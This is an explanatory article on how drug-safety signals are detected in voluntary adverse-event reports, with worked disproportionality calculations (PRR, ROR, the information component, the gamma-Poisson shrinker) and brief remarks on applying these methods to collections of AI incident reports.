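# Drug-safety signal detection methods applied to AI incident reports

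## What is a drug-safety signal, and why look for one in voluntary reports?

Pharmacovigilance means finding, assessing and preventing the harms that medicines cause once they are in general use. Much of it relies on reports that patients, doctors and drug companies submit when they suspect a medicine has hurt someone. The World Health Organization (WHO), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) hold tens of millions of these reports, and analysts search them for drugs and ailments that appear together more often than expected. A combination that looks worth investigating is called a signal. Embi (2021) proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" for the same kind of monitoring of algorithms in health care. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the lessons also apply to AI systems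 outside medicine.

### What clinical trials miss

Every new medicine goes through clinical trials before it reaches the market, but regulators still have to learn about side effects from voluntary reports. WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification* explains that trials study a fairly small number of selected people for a short time.

The small number of participants matters most for rare reactions. Studies done before approval generally have no more than 3,000 participants, according to Balendran and colleagues. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 people who take it, and all 3,000 participants in a study take it. Each has a 0.9999 chance of avoiding liver failure, so the chance that all of them avoid it is 0.9999^3,000, or about 0.74. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore only about 26%.

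Suppose a drug causes liver failure in about 1 in 10,000 patients. Many trials give half of the participants a placebo or an older drug, so a trial of 3,000 people may give the new drug to only 1,500, which leaves a 14% chance of seeing any cases. One case wouldn't settle much, since people also get liver failure for other reasons, and even if all 3,000 took the drug, the chance of two or more cases would be under 4%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a company would need to give the drug to about 30,000 people. If a million patients take it after approval, around 100 of them will have the reaction.

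Trials can miss reactions because of who takes part and how long they run, as well as how many people they include. They tend to leave out the very young, the very old, people with several illnesses and people on other drugs. If a reaction happens only in patients with failing kidneys, a trial without such patients will miss it however large it is. A one-year trial of any size will also miss a tumour that takes five years to grow.

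### Thalidomide and the first reporting schemes

Thalidomide made this gap a concern for governments. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It damaged embryos, and by the usual estimate 10,000 babies were born with missing or shortened limbs or other defects. Individual doctors raised the alarm, including the Australian obstetrician William McBride. He wrote to *The Lancet* in December 1961 about malformed babies born to women who had taken the drug, and asked whether other readers had seen the same.

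McBride's letter was in effect a spontaneous report, which is a report of a suspected harm that a patient, professional or company sends in outside any planned study. Few countries then had an office to collect such reports, but many set one up over the following years. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, named after the colour of its form, dates from 1964. In 1968 WHO began to pool national reports in its Programme for International Drug Monitoring. *Birth defects reporting and the use of dydrogesterone*, a recent study of the programme's database, VigiBase, traces the database's origin to the aftermath of the thalidomide disaster. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish foundation, now runs the programme for more than 180 member countries and regions.

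### What one report contains, and who sends it

In an invented example, a pharmacist reports that a 71-year-old woman started a new blood-pressure drug on 3 March, woke with a swollen face on 10 March, and recovered after she stopped taking it. She was also on aspirin. The report includes her age and sex, the drug's dose and dates, the reason for taking it, perhaps the batch number, the course of the reaction, and the pharmacist's occupation. The pharmacist also assigns each drug a role. *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients* lists the roles in VigiBase as suspected, interacting and concomitant (taken at the same time but not suspected). Here the blood-pressure drug would be suspected and the aspirin concomitant, and both labels are the pharmacist's opinion.

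Someone then translates the "swollen face" into a standard term from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), a shared vocabulary of medical events. The later analysis depends on this step, because a computer can count reports of the same event together only if they are coded the same way.

The threshold for reporting is deliberately low. EMA's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) asks anyone who experiences a suspected side effect to report it, even if it is unclear whether the medicine caused it and even if the package leaflet already lists it. The reports are voluntary in that doctors and patients mostly choose whether to make them, but companies are legally required to pass on those they receive.

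Voluntary reports vary in source and completeness. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, tallied the FDA's drug reports on a single day in March 2026. Consumers sent 48% of them and health professionals 49%, although the second figure also includes manufacturers' submissions. The patient's age was missing from 38.5% of reports and sex from 12.4%.

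### The main databases

Four collections dominate the field.

| Database | What it covers | Who runs it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| VigiBase | Medicines and vaccines, worldwide | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for WHO | 42.4 million reports (end of 2025) |
| EudraVigilance | Medicines and vaccines authorised or on trial in the European Economic Area | EMA | 31.3 million reports on 17.9 million cases (end of 2025) |
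| FAERS (FDA Adverse Event Reporting System) | Drugs and biological products | FDA | 26.3 million reports (end of 2025) or 32.8 million (March 2026) |
| VAERS (Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System) | Vaccines, United States | FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 2.7 million reports (end of 2025) |

The European figures come from EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The number of reports depends on what is counted, because one patient's case can produce a first report and several follow-ups, and about 2.2 million of the reports concern clinical trials. The other year-end figures come from *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). Its total for FAERS is 6.5 million lower than the one Lakhan read off the FDA's dashboard ten weeks later. New reports explain little of that gap, since the dashboard showed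 fewer than 400,000 for 2026. The gap more likely comes from differences in how the two sources treat follow-ups and duplicates.

Adding up the figures in the table would also be a mistake, because many reports appear in more than one database. Panajotovikj and Mestres found about 11.1 million reports in both VigiBase and FAERS. Nearly two-thirds of the post-authorisation reports that EudraVigilance received in 2025 came from outside the European Economic Area. Britain's medicines regulator still runs the Yellow Card scheme, and the scheme's reports also go to VigiBase.

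On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform meant to replace seven databases. It first covered drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal products, and the FDA promised to add medical devices, human food and tobacco products by the end of May. The public can now see drug reports in near real time instead of quarterly, as under FAERS. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* that the agency had not explained how it would check claims at that speed.

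So far the merger looks less extensive than the announcement suggested. Lakhan describes AEMS as a new interface to FAERS, which still holds the data. Fiscus (2026) stresses in *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* that VAERS keeps its own website, reporting channels and rules. Companies' reporting duties have not changed, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). The device reports also seem to have missed their planned date for moving into AEMS. FDA's download page for these reports, *MDR Data Files*, still described the move as upcoming when it already listed 1.4 million device records for 2026. That is about half of the 2025 total, which suggests the page dates from around the middle of the year.

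### What counts as a signal

EMA defines a safety signal as information on one or more observed adverse reactions that a medicine may have caused and that "warrant further investigation". The longer definition in EU rules, which derives from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), is stricter. It requires that the information suggest a new link between a product and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and that someone judge the link likely enough to be worth checking.

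In 2025, EMA's safety committee examined a possible new risk and a new aspect of a known one. The first involved reports of elderly people who needed hospital care after a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The second involved clozapine, an antipsychotic that doctors have long known can destroy white blood cells.

A computer can flag a drug and event pair because the numbers look high, but under this definition the flag becomes a signal only after a person has reviewed it and judged it plausible. Even then, it doesn't prove that the drug caused the event. The committee assessed 60 signals in 2025. By the end of the year, it had recommended new product information for 26 of them and found that 12 needed only routine monitoring, while 21 were still open.

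### Three unknowns behind every count

Why does anyone need special methods for this? The obvious approach would be to count the reports for each drug and worry about the drugs with the most. The trouble is that the number of reports one should expect is a product of three things:

reports = people exposed × chance that an exposed person has the event × chance that someone reports it

The database records the number of reports about a drug, but not how many people took it, how many of them were harmed, or what share of those cases doctors reported. Suppose three drugs each have 100 reports of liver failure. Ten million people took the first, 1 in 10,000 of them had liver failure, and doctors reported a tenth of the cases. One million people took the second, 1 in 1,000 had liver failure, and doctors again reported a tenth of the cases. One million people took the third and 1 in 10,000 had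 liver failure, but doctors reported every case because of a newspaper story. The second drug is ten times as dangerous as the other two, but we can't tell this from the report counts alone.

The middle factor covers everyone who has the event while on the drug, including those who would have had it anyway. The person filling in the form usually can't tell whether the drug caused the event, and the FDA warns that the underlying disease or another drug may have caused it instead.

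Report counts are hard to interpret. Lakhan found 662,612 reports under the name Humira, an injection for arthritis and related diseases, and 492,061 under aspirin. Humira may well be the riskier drug, but these totals can't establish that, because they also depend on prescribing, years on the market and reporting habits. American medicines did not become twice as dangerous between 2014 and 2022, although yearly reports to FAERS doubled from 1.2 million to 2.4 million. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, which covers medical devices, rules out using the reports to calculate or compare rates of harm, partly because of under-reporting and the unknown frequency of use.

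Voluntary reports are worth searching mainly because of their reach. They cover everybody who takes the drug, including patients excluded from trials, for as long as people keep taking it. Nobody has to guess beforehand which harm to look for. According to *Evaluation of the safety profile of rotavirus vaccines*, such systems provide the most information for the lowest upkeep and can show unexpected patterns, though not causes. Regulators have therefore kept using the reports and looked for calculations that don't need the missing numbers, chiefly ones that compare a drug's reports with those for other drugs.

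Collections of AI incidents, meaning events in which the use or malfunction of an AI system caused or contributed to harm, have the same three unknowns. Balendran and colleagues cite a count of 10,196 AI incidents and hazards since 2014. If one chatbot appears in such a collection five times as often as another, it may fail more often, have five times as many users, or belong to a company that journalists watch more closely. The developer can usually see how much people use the system, and so knows more about use than most drug companies do, but an outsider with only the list of incidents cannot tell how much each factor contributes.

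## How can reports reveal a problem when nobody knows how many people were exposed?

When analysts don't know how many patients took a drug, they can compare the share of its reports that describe a particular event with the share for other drugs. Suppose 5% of the reports on one drug describe a severe allergic reaction, compared with 0.5% of the reports on other drugs. That gap needs an explanation whether a thousand people took the drug or ten million did. This comparison is called disproportionality analysis, and the other drugs' reports are the comparator. Kant, van Hunsel and van Puijenbroek (2022), in *Numbers of spontaneous reports*, describe the other reports as a proxy for the user numbers that reporting systems usually lack.

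### The two-by-two table

The calculation begins with a table that sorts every report by whether it names the drug and whether it mentions the event.

| | With the event | Without the event |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the drug | a | b |
| Reports on other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the event's share of the drug's reports divided by its share of the comparator's reports:

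PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) makes the same comparison with odds, meaning the number of reports with the event divided by the number without it:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (a × d) / (b × c)

Both ratios equal 1 when the event makes up the same share of reports for the drug as for the rest of the database. They are close for rare events and differ more for common ones. Postigo gives a made-up example in *EV-M5b*, an EMA training course for drug companies. A drug has 15 reports of nausea and 100 reports of other things, while the rest of the database has 5,000 reports of nausea and 100,000 of other things. The ROR is 3 and the PRR is about 2.7.

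### Diclofenac and anaphylaxis

For a real case, van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, give counts from Lareb, the Dutch centre that collects these reports. They looked at the painkiller diclofenac and anaphylaxis, a sudden and sometimes fatal allergic reaction. Their 17,399 reports date from 1990 to 1999 and concern patients older than 10. The original table separates men from women, and adding the two together gives this:

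| | Anaphylaxis | No anaphylaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Diclofenac | 30 | 512 |
| Other drugs | 91 | 16,766 |

Anaphylaxis appears in 30 of the 542 diclofenac reports, or 5.5%, and in 91 of the 16,857 other reports, or 0.54%. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is therefore 10.3. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) is (30 × 16,766) / (512 × 91), or 10.8.

Comparing the actual count with the expected count also shows the excess. The expected count is the number of reports the pair would have if drug and event were unrelated in the database. Across all drugs, 121 of 17,399 reports mention anaphylaxis. At that rate, 3.8 of the drug's 542 reports would mention it, but Lareb had 30 that did.

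Some of that excess could be luck, so analysts put a 95% confidence interval around the ROR. They do this on the logarithmic scale, with a formula that is still standard in 2026 papers such as *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*:

standard error of ln(ROR) = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

For diclofenac, the standard error is √(1/30 + 1/512 + 1/91 + 1/16,766), or 0.215. The natural logarithm of 10.8 is 2.38. Subtracting and adding 1.96 standard errors, then converting back from logarithms, gives an interval from 7.1 to 16.5.

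Most of the uncertainty in the ROR comes from the smallest of its four counts. If Lareb had held only 54 diclofenac reports, 3 of them about anaphylaxis, the ROR would still be 10.8, but its interval would run from 3.3 to 35. Analysts often pull ratios based on so few reports towards 1, a correction known as shrinkage.

The intervals that van der Heijden and colleagues report for the two sexes are too narrow. For men they give an ROR of 12.4 with a 95% interval of 8.7 to 17.8, which extends only one standard error each way. The 95% interval should be about 6.1 to 25. For women it should be 5.9 to 17 instead of 7.6 to 13.1. The finding still holds, since even the corrected intervals lie far above 1.

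### When a ratio becomes a flag

A regulator with thousands of drugs needs a fixed rule for which pairs to look at. The classic one comes from Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, who worked with Britain's Yellow Card reports. Under the Evans criteria a pair needs:

- a PRR of at least 2
- a chi-squared value of at least 4
- at least 3 reports

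Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from what they would be if drug and event were unrelated. In a table of this size, chance alone would push it above 3.84 about one time in twenty. The pair of diclofenac and anaphylaxis passes easily, with a PRR of 10.3, a chi-squared of about 183 and 30 reports.

The EU has moved from the PRR to the ROR. An older rule, which survives in EMA's catalogue of studies, asked for at least three reports and a PRR whose 95% interval lay wholly above 1. Candore, Monzon and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non-Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance*, set out the conditions that replaced it:

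- The lower end of the ROR's 95% interval is above 1.
- There are at least 5 reports, or at least 3 if the drug is on the EU's list for additional monitoring, which consists largely of new medicines.
- The event is on a list of Important Medical Events.

EMA's software calculates the ROR separately for Europe, North America, Japan, the rest of Asia and the rest of the world. A drug-event pair that passes in any one region is called a "signal of disproportionate reporting", though it is still only a flag. In 2025 EMA produced 14,555 monitoring reports of this kind, on 2,799 active substances. According to EMA's *Signal management*, reviewers also look at reports of certain serious conditions that medicines often cause, whatever the ratio.

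The British and European rules can give different results. Van der Heijden and colleagues also counted reports of heart failure, including swelling that may indicate it, in patients over 50. They found 78 among the 1,775 reports that listed a diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed water) and 227 among the 8,047 that didn't. The PRR is 1.56, too low for the Evans criteria. The ROR is 1.58 with an interval of about 1.2 to 2.1, so the pair would meet the EU's requirements for the ratio and the number of reports.

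This flag would probably be misleading, because doctors prescribe diuretics *for* heart failure. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) nevertheless argues for a low threshold on the ratio, because a stricter one could miss reactions that a drug makes only somewhat more likely. It recommends controlling false alarms by requiring more reports instead. It also treats the choice of thresholds as much more important than the choice between statistics such as the PRR and ROR, which perform about equally well with suitable thresholds.

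### Why the number of patients drops out

Each count in the table, like any other report count, is the product of three unknowns: exposure, risk and the chance of a report. The derivation needs one assumption, that the chance of a report is itself the product of a factor for the drug and a factor for the event. For example, people report problems with new drugs more readily than problems with old ones, and they are more likely to report a death than an upset stomach.

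Let N be the number of people who took the drug and M the number who took the comparator. Among people on the drug, R₁ is the chance of the event and R₀ the chance of some other event. Q₁ and Q₀ are the same chances for people on the comparator. The reporting factors are s for the drug, u for the comparator, v₁ for the event and v₀ for other events. The cells are then:

a = N × R₁ × s × v₁

b = N × R₀ × s × v₀

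c = M × Q₁ × u × v₁

d = M × Q₀ × u × v₀

Dividing a by b removes N and s, because both cells contain them. Dividing c by d removes M and u. That leaves

a / b = (R₁ × v₁) / (R₀ × v₀)

c / d = (Q₁ × v₁) / (Q₀ × v₀)

The event factors v₁ and v₀ are the same in both lines, so they disappear when one line is divided by the other:

ROR = (R₁ / R₀) / (Q₁ / Q₀)

The result contains neither the number of people who took the drug nor any reporting factor. Van der Heijden and colleagues reach the same conclusion using slightly different notation. They mention estimates that doctors sometimes report only 1 in 70 reactions. If doctors reported 1 in 70 reactions for every drug and every event, the ROR would be the same, apart from chance, as if they had reported them all, but its confidence interval would be wider.

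N and s cancel out of the PRR in the same way, but v₁ doesn't fully cancel, because a + b and c + d include the event's own reports. Suppose doctors became twice as likely to report anaphylaxis, whatever the drug. In the Dutch table, 30 would become 60 and 91 would become 182. The ROR would stay at 10.8, while the PRR would fall from 10.3 to 9.8. The difference hardly matters for rare events.

The algebra is simplified by treating the comparator as one drug and "other events" as one event, when both are mixtures. The number of people who took each of the *other* drugs still matters, because a popular drug contributes more reports to c and d. And if the other side effects of the drug under study are mostly deadly, doctors will report more of them and b will be larger than the formula implies. The terms that cancel exactly are the number of people on the drug under study, that drug's reporting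 factor, and the reporting factor of the event under study.

### What does not cancel

The earlier example of three drugs with 100 reports of liver failure each shows what the ratio can and can't distinguish. Suppose 1% of the people on each drug have some other problem, and doctors report a tenth of those problems. In the rest of the database, there is one report of liver failure for every 100 reports of other problems.

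| Drug | People who took it | Chance of liver failure | Share of liver failures reported | a | b | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |
| B | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| C | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | All | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

The ROR distinguishes the dangerous drug B from drug A, which the raw counts could not do. But it can't distinguish B from C, because the newspaper story about drug C made doctors report every liver failure without making them report other problems more often. If the story had made them report *all* problems with drug C ten times as often, b would have been 10,000 and the ROR would have been 1.

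In the algebra, the story multiplies cell a by some number k and leaves the other cells alone, so the ROR is k times what it should be. Drug-safety specialists call this effect of publicity notoriety bias, but k can differ from 1 without any publicity. Van der Heijden and colleagues give the example of hair loss, which patients on chemotherapy expect and doctors rarely report, making k less than 1. Terbinafine, an antifungal drug, seldom causes hair loss, but people mostly take it to improve the look of their nails, and Lareb receives relatively many complaints of hair loss, making k greater than 1.

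Analysts cannot determine k from the reports alone, so they have to ask how large it could plausibly be. For diclofenac to be no worse than other drugs, doctors would have to be about eleven times as likely to report a case of anaphylaxis after diclofenac as their general reporting habits for the drug and the reaction would suggest. Van der Heijden and colleagues think that unlikely. For the diuretics, a k of 1.6 would explain all of the excess reports, which is much more plausible.

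Sometimes k cancels too. Van der Heijden and colleagues split the diuretic reports by whether the patient was also taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen. The ROR for diuretics and heart failure was 1.29 without the painkiller and 3.04 with it. Doctors may well over-report or under-report heart failure in people on diuretics. If they do so to the same degree in both groups, k multiplies both RORs and cancels when one is divided by the other. The result, 2.35, suggests that adding the painkiller makes heart failure more likely in people on diuretics. EMA uses a similar comparison for children. According to Postigo, it requires both the ROR among children and the ratio of that ROR to the ROR among everyone else to be significantly above 1.

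### What a ratio of 4 means

It doesn't mean four times the risk. The formula for the ROR can be rearranged as

ROR = (R₁ / Q₁) / (R₀ / Q₀)

The numerator is the relative risk of the event, or how many times as likely it is on the drug as on the comparator. The denominator is the relative risk of all other events. An ROR of 4 could come from a drug that makes the event four times as likely and doesn't change the risk of other events. It could also come from one that makes the event eight times as likely and other events twice as likely, or one that doesn't change the risk of the event but makes other events a quarter as likely. For the same reason, an ROR below 1 doesn't prove that the drug protects against the event.

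In *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004), Rothman, Lanes and Sacks agree that the PRR doesn't estimate relative risk, but they argue that the ROR can if analysts treat the database as a source of data for a case-control study. Such a study compares people who have a disease (the cases) with people who don't (the controls) to see which group was more often exposed to a suspected cause. Here the reports of the event would supply the cases, and the analyst would choose the controls from the other reports.

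The rearranged formula shows that the controls should be reports of events that are equally likely on the drug and on the comparator, so that the denominator equals 1. Such controls are hard to find in a database where people report events mostly because they suspect the drug. The k from the previous example would also have to be 1.

The review *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* reports that studies comparing these ratios with relative risks from epidemiological research found only a moderate to weak correlation, and only for certain kinds of reaction. The review therefore allows the size of a ratio to influence which pairs are examined first, but only when no trial or epidemiological data exist. Kant and colleagues state outright that the level of disproportionality does not indicate how often an event occurs in the population.

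This method can't detect a problem that increases all of a product's side effects equally. If a factory fault made every side effect of a drug five times as likely, cells a and b would both grow fivefold and the ROR would not change. The method would also miss an update that made an AI model fail more often in every way to the same degree. EMA suggests also watching the total number of reports per product, which could reveal manufacturing faults or growing abuse of a medicine. But those totals can raise false alarms, because they also jump whenever a drug gets publicity or a vaccine's season begins.

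Additional reports of one side effect also lower the ROR for a drug's other side effects. If 1,000 reports of stomach bleeding were added to the diclofenac row, the ROR for anaphylaxis would drop from 10.8 to 3.7, even though diclofenac would be causing just as much anaphylaxis as before. Reports on other drugs can also lower the ROR by increasing cell c, an effect known as masking.

### Choosing the comparator

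Since Q₁ and Q₀ describe the comparator, a different comparator gives a different ratio. Suppose a cancer drug has 1,000 reports, 40 of them about heart failure. If heart failure appears in 1% of the reports on all other drugs, the ROR is 4.1. If it appears in 4% of the reports on other cancer drugs, the ROR against those drugs is 1.0. Both ratios are correct. The first raises the suspicion that the drug harms the heart. The second suggests that it does so no more than other cancer drugs, or that the cancer itself causes the heart failure.

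Most routine screening uses the whole database, or all the reports from one region, as the comparison group. EMA's guideline assumes that the other reports cover a wide variety of products, most of which have nothing to do with the event. If so, the event's share of those reports reflects how often it occurs among people taking any medicine. This works best for events that could happen to anyone. Confounding by indication, where patients on the drug differ from other patients in a way that affects the event, makes the comparison unreliable, as with diuretics and heart failure.

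One remedy is to compare the drug with others that doctors prescribe for the same condition. *Fluoroquinolones and the risk of panic attacks*, a 2026 study, compares one family of antibiotics with azithromycin and another common antibiotic treatment. Panic caused by being ill with an infection should then appear in both groups of reports. *Metabolic and Inflammatory Adverse Drug Reactions Associated with Amlodipine* does the same for a blood-pressure drug, and uses only reports from health professionals. Analysts can also compare the drug with a mix of other drugs but restrict which patients they include. *Pharmacovigilance of Androgen Receptor Pathway Inhibitors in Prostate Cancer* limits the comparison to reports that match on age, sex and disease.

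Comparing a drug with others in its class can show whether a problem is specific to that drug or shared by the class. *Post-Marketing Safety Profile of Mirikizumab* compares mirikizumab first with everything in the FDA's database and then with three related drugs for inflammatory diseases. Using both comparisons is sensible because a reaction caused by the whole class won't stand out when the drug is compared only with its class, and an analyst might then conclude that the drug was harmless.

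The Italian and Swedish review recommends starting with the full database and using restricted comparisons as secondary checks, with the comparators chosen in advance. An analyst who chose them afterwards could keep trying comparators until a flag appeared or disappeared. Narrow comparators also leave fewer reports in c and d, which widens the confidence interval. EMA's guideline reports that splitting the data into subgroups, such as regions or age groups, improves screening in large international databases but may not help in small ones.

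The narrowest comparison group is a single rival drug. *Comparative Reporting Patterns of Rabeprazole and Other Proton Pump Inhibitors in EudraVigilance* compares one stomach-acid drug with another and leaves out the rest of the database. The review advises against using such head-to-head ratios to rank drugs by safety, partly because people may report the two drugs at different overall rates, but that difference cancels out of the ROR. The stronger objections are that doctors may link a particular event to one drug more readily than to the other, and that the two drugs may differ in all their other side effects. It is also impossible to tell from the ratio which of the two drugs is unusual.

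## How do Bayesian methods handle small counts?

Most drug and event pairs have too few reports for an ordinary ratio to be reliable. *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data* (Norén, 2005) describes the WHO database when it held about 3 million reports, on 14,000 drugs and nearly 2,000 kinds of event. Of the more than 20 million possible pairs, only about 600,000 had any reports, and at least half of those had just one or two.

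The expected count for a drug-event pair is often far below 1. Suppose a drug has 10 reports and an event appears in 0.33% of all reports. The expected count for the pair is 0.033, so a single report is about 30 times as many as expected. The ratio of observed to expected reports can't take any value between 0 and about 30, because the observed count is always a whole number.

The usual confidence interval for the ROR gives limited protection against chance findings when counts are very small, because its formula is an approximation that works badly with such counts. Norén imagines a new drug with two reports, one of which mentions a very common event that has 100,000 reports in the database. The expected count is 0.07, and the ROR is 29, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 464, which lies wholly above 1. Yet even if the drug had nothing to do with the event, there would be about a 1 in 15 chance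 that at least one of its two reports mentioned the event.

The British and European rules address this by requiring a minimum number of reports. But a fixed minimum of three doesn't distinguish three reports where 0.1 were expected from three where 1 was. Shrinkage instead pulls the ratio towards 1, strongly when there is little data and hardly at all when there is a lot. The usual methods are Bayesian. They start with an assumption about how large the ratio is likely to be (the prior) and update it with the reports to get a revised range of likely values (the posterior).

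### The information component

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has screened the WHO database in this way since 1998. Bate, Lindquist, Edwards and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation*, introduced the measure it uses, the information component (IC):

IC = log₂ [P(drug and event) / (P(drug) × P(event))]

Here P is the probability that a report mentions the drug, the event, or both together. If the drug and event are unrelated in the database, the fraction is 1 and the IC is 0. An IC of 1 means twice as many reports as expected, 2 means four times as many, and −1 means half as many. The "neural network" in the title can do more, but screening uses only the IC for each pair.

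The centre's researchers later simplified the estimate. With O for the observed count and E for the expected count, the version in the pvda R documentation's *Information component*, which describes a software package for these calculations, is

IC = log₂ [(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts is like adding imaginary data in which half a report was expected and half a report arrived. The added 0.5 is much larger than an expected count of 0.033 but makes almost no difference to one of 100. In Bayesian terms, this is equivalent to giving the true ratio a gamma prior, a distribution over positive numbers, with an average of 1. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of one report where 0.01 were expected. The same prior reduces that ratio from 100 to 2.94.

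Analysts then look at IC025, the lower end of the 95% interval, and flag the pair if it is above 0. Software can calculate it exactly from the posterior, but there is an approximation that needs only a calculator, which *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, a 2026 study of eye drops, uses:

IC025 ≈ IC − 3.3 × (O + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (O + 0.5)^(−3/2)

Here is what it gives for three invented pairs:

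| Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Shrunken ratio | IC | IC025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 30 | 2.8 | 1.5 | −2.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 30 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 300 | 100 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

With one report, the interval runs from 0.2 to about 9 times the expected number. An analyst learns almost nothing from this count and would normally wait for more reports, unless the first one is striking.

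A pair with three reports against 0.1 expected is different, although the raw ratio is the same. If the drug and event were unrelated, three or more reports would occur in only about one in 6,500 such pairs. The pair is worth investigating, starting with whether the three reports concern three different patients. If two of them are duplicates of each other, the observed count drops to 2, IC025 drops to about −0.5 and the pair is no longer flagged.

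The pair with 300 reports has the smallest raw ratio and the highest IC025. Chance is no longer a serious explanation, and the analyst would learn little from another hundred reports. But they still need to check whether something other than the drug, such as the disease it treats, explains the excess.

Two reports can never produce a flag under this formula, however small the expected count. Three can if the expected count is below about a third. (The pvda documentation states that the observed count must exceed 3, but its own formula gives about 0.5 for three reports with 0.1 expected.)

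The Dutch data include 30 reports of anaphylaxis after diclofenac, where 3.8 were expected. Shrinkage lowers the observed-to-expected ratio from 8.0 to 7.1, and IC025 is 2.2. Even before shrinkage, the ratio is lower than the PRR of 10.3 because the expected count includes diclofenac's own reports. Norén points out that this can hide a problem when one drug supplies much of the data. The ratio is also capped for common events. If half of all reports mention an event, no drug can have more than twice the expected number.

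### DuMouchel's gamma-Poisson shrinker

The IC starts from the same prior in every database. William DuMouchel's *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), which used the FDA's reports, proposed estimating the prior from the data instead. The FDA adopted a later version of this method, the gamma-Poisson shrinker, because the PRR makes no adjustment for small counts.

DuMouchel first assumes that each pair has a true ratio, λ, and that the observed count follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λ × E. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible number of reports when reports arrive independently at a steady average rate. With E = 0.1 and λ = 1, there will usually be no reports and occasionally one.

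DuMouchel uses a mixture of two gamma distributions as the prior for λ. Most drugs don't cause most events, so most pairs should have a λ close to 1, and a smaller number should have a much higher λ. Each gamma distribution has two parameters, a shape α and a rate β, and its mean is α/β. A fifth parameter gives the share of pairs that belong to the first distribution.

A computer then searches for the five numbers that make the counts in the whole database most probable. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because the prior comes from the data. The method then uses the general pattern of ratios in the database to help judge each pair, even one with a single report.

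The last step updates the prior for each pair. After O reports with E expected, each gamma distribution has a new shape of α + O and a new rate of β + E. Each distribution's share also changes, depending on how well it predicted the count.

Suppose the search found that 90% of pairs come from a gamma distribution with α = 4 and β = 4, whose average is 1, and 10% from one with α = 1 and β = 0.2, whose average is 5. These numbers are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. For the pair with three reports and 0.1 expected:

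- The first distribution gives a chance of about 1 in 3,800 of exactly three reports, and the second about 1 in 40.
- The probability that the pair belongs to the second group therefore rises from 10% to 91%.
- The average λ is now 7/4.1, or 1.7, if the pair belongs to the first group, and 4/0.3, or 13.3, if it belongs to the second.

DuMouchel averages the logarithm of λ over the posterior and converts the result back from logarithms to get a single score, the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), which is 9.8 here. There is a 5% chance that λ is below EB05, the lower end of a 90% interval. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives an EB05 of at least 2 as the usual threshold for a flag.

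| Observed | Expected | EBGM | EB05 | EB05 at least 2? | IC025 above 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 1.9 | 0.5 | No | No |
| 3 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 1.7 | No | Yes |
| 300 | 100 | 3.0 | 2.7 | Yes | Yes |

The two methods disagree about the middle pair. Its EBGM is high, but a 9% chance that it belongs to the ordinary group keeps its EB05 below 2. A fourth report with the same expected count would raise EB05 to about 6. The disagreement is mostly about thresholds. An IC025 above 0 means the lower end of the interval is above the expected count, whereas an EB05 of at least 2 means it is at least double that count. *Two decades of prescription opioid-related cardiovascular safety signals*, a 2026 study of FDA reports, calls EBGM the most conservative of the popular methods, but that doesn't show which method is more often right.

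Two gamma distributions may describe a real database poorly. Many drug-reaction pairs have no reports because they are impossible, such as a drug taken by mouth and a reaction at an injection site. Tan and colleagues recommend checking for an excess of such zeros before using the shrinker. They also describe newer methods with more flexible priors, which estimated the size of the ratio better in simulations but were about as good as the older Bayesian methods at deciding which pairs to flag. Another extension uses regression to adjust for the other drugs named in a report.

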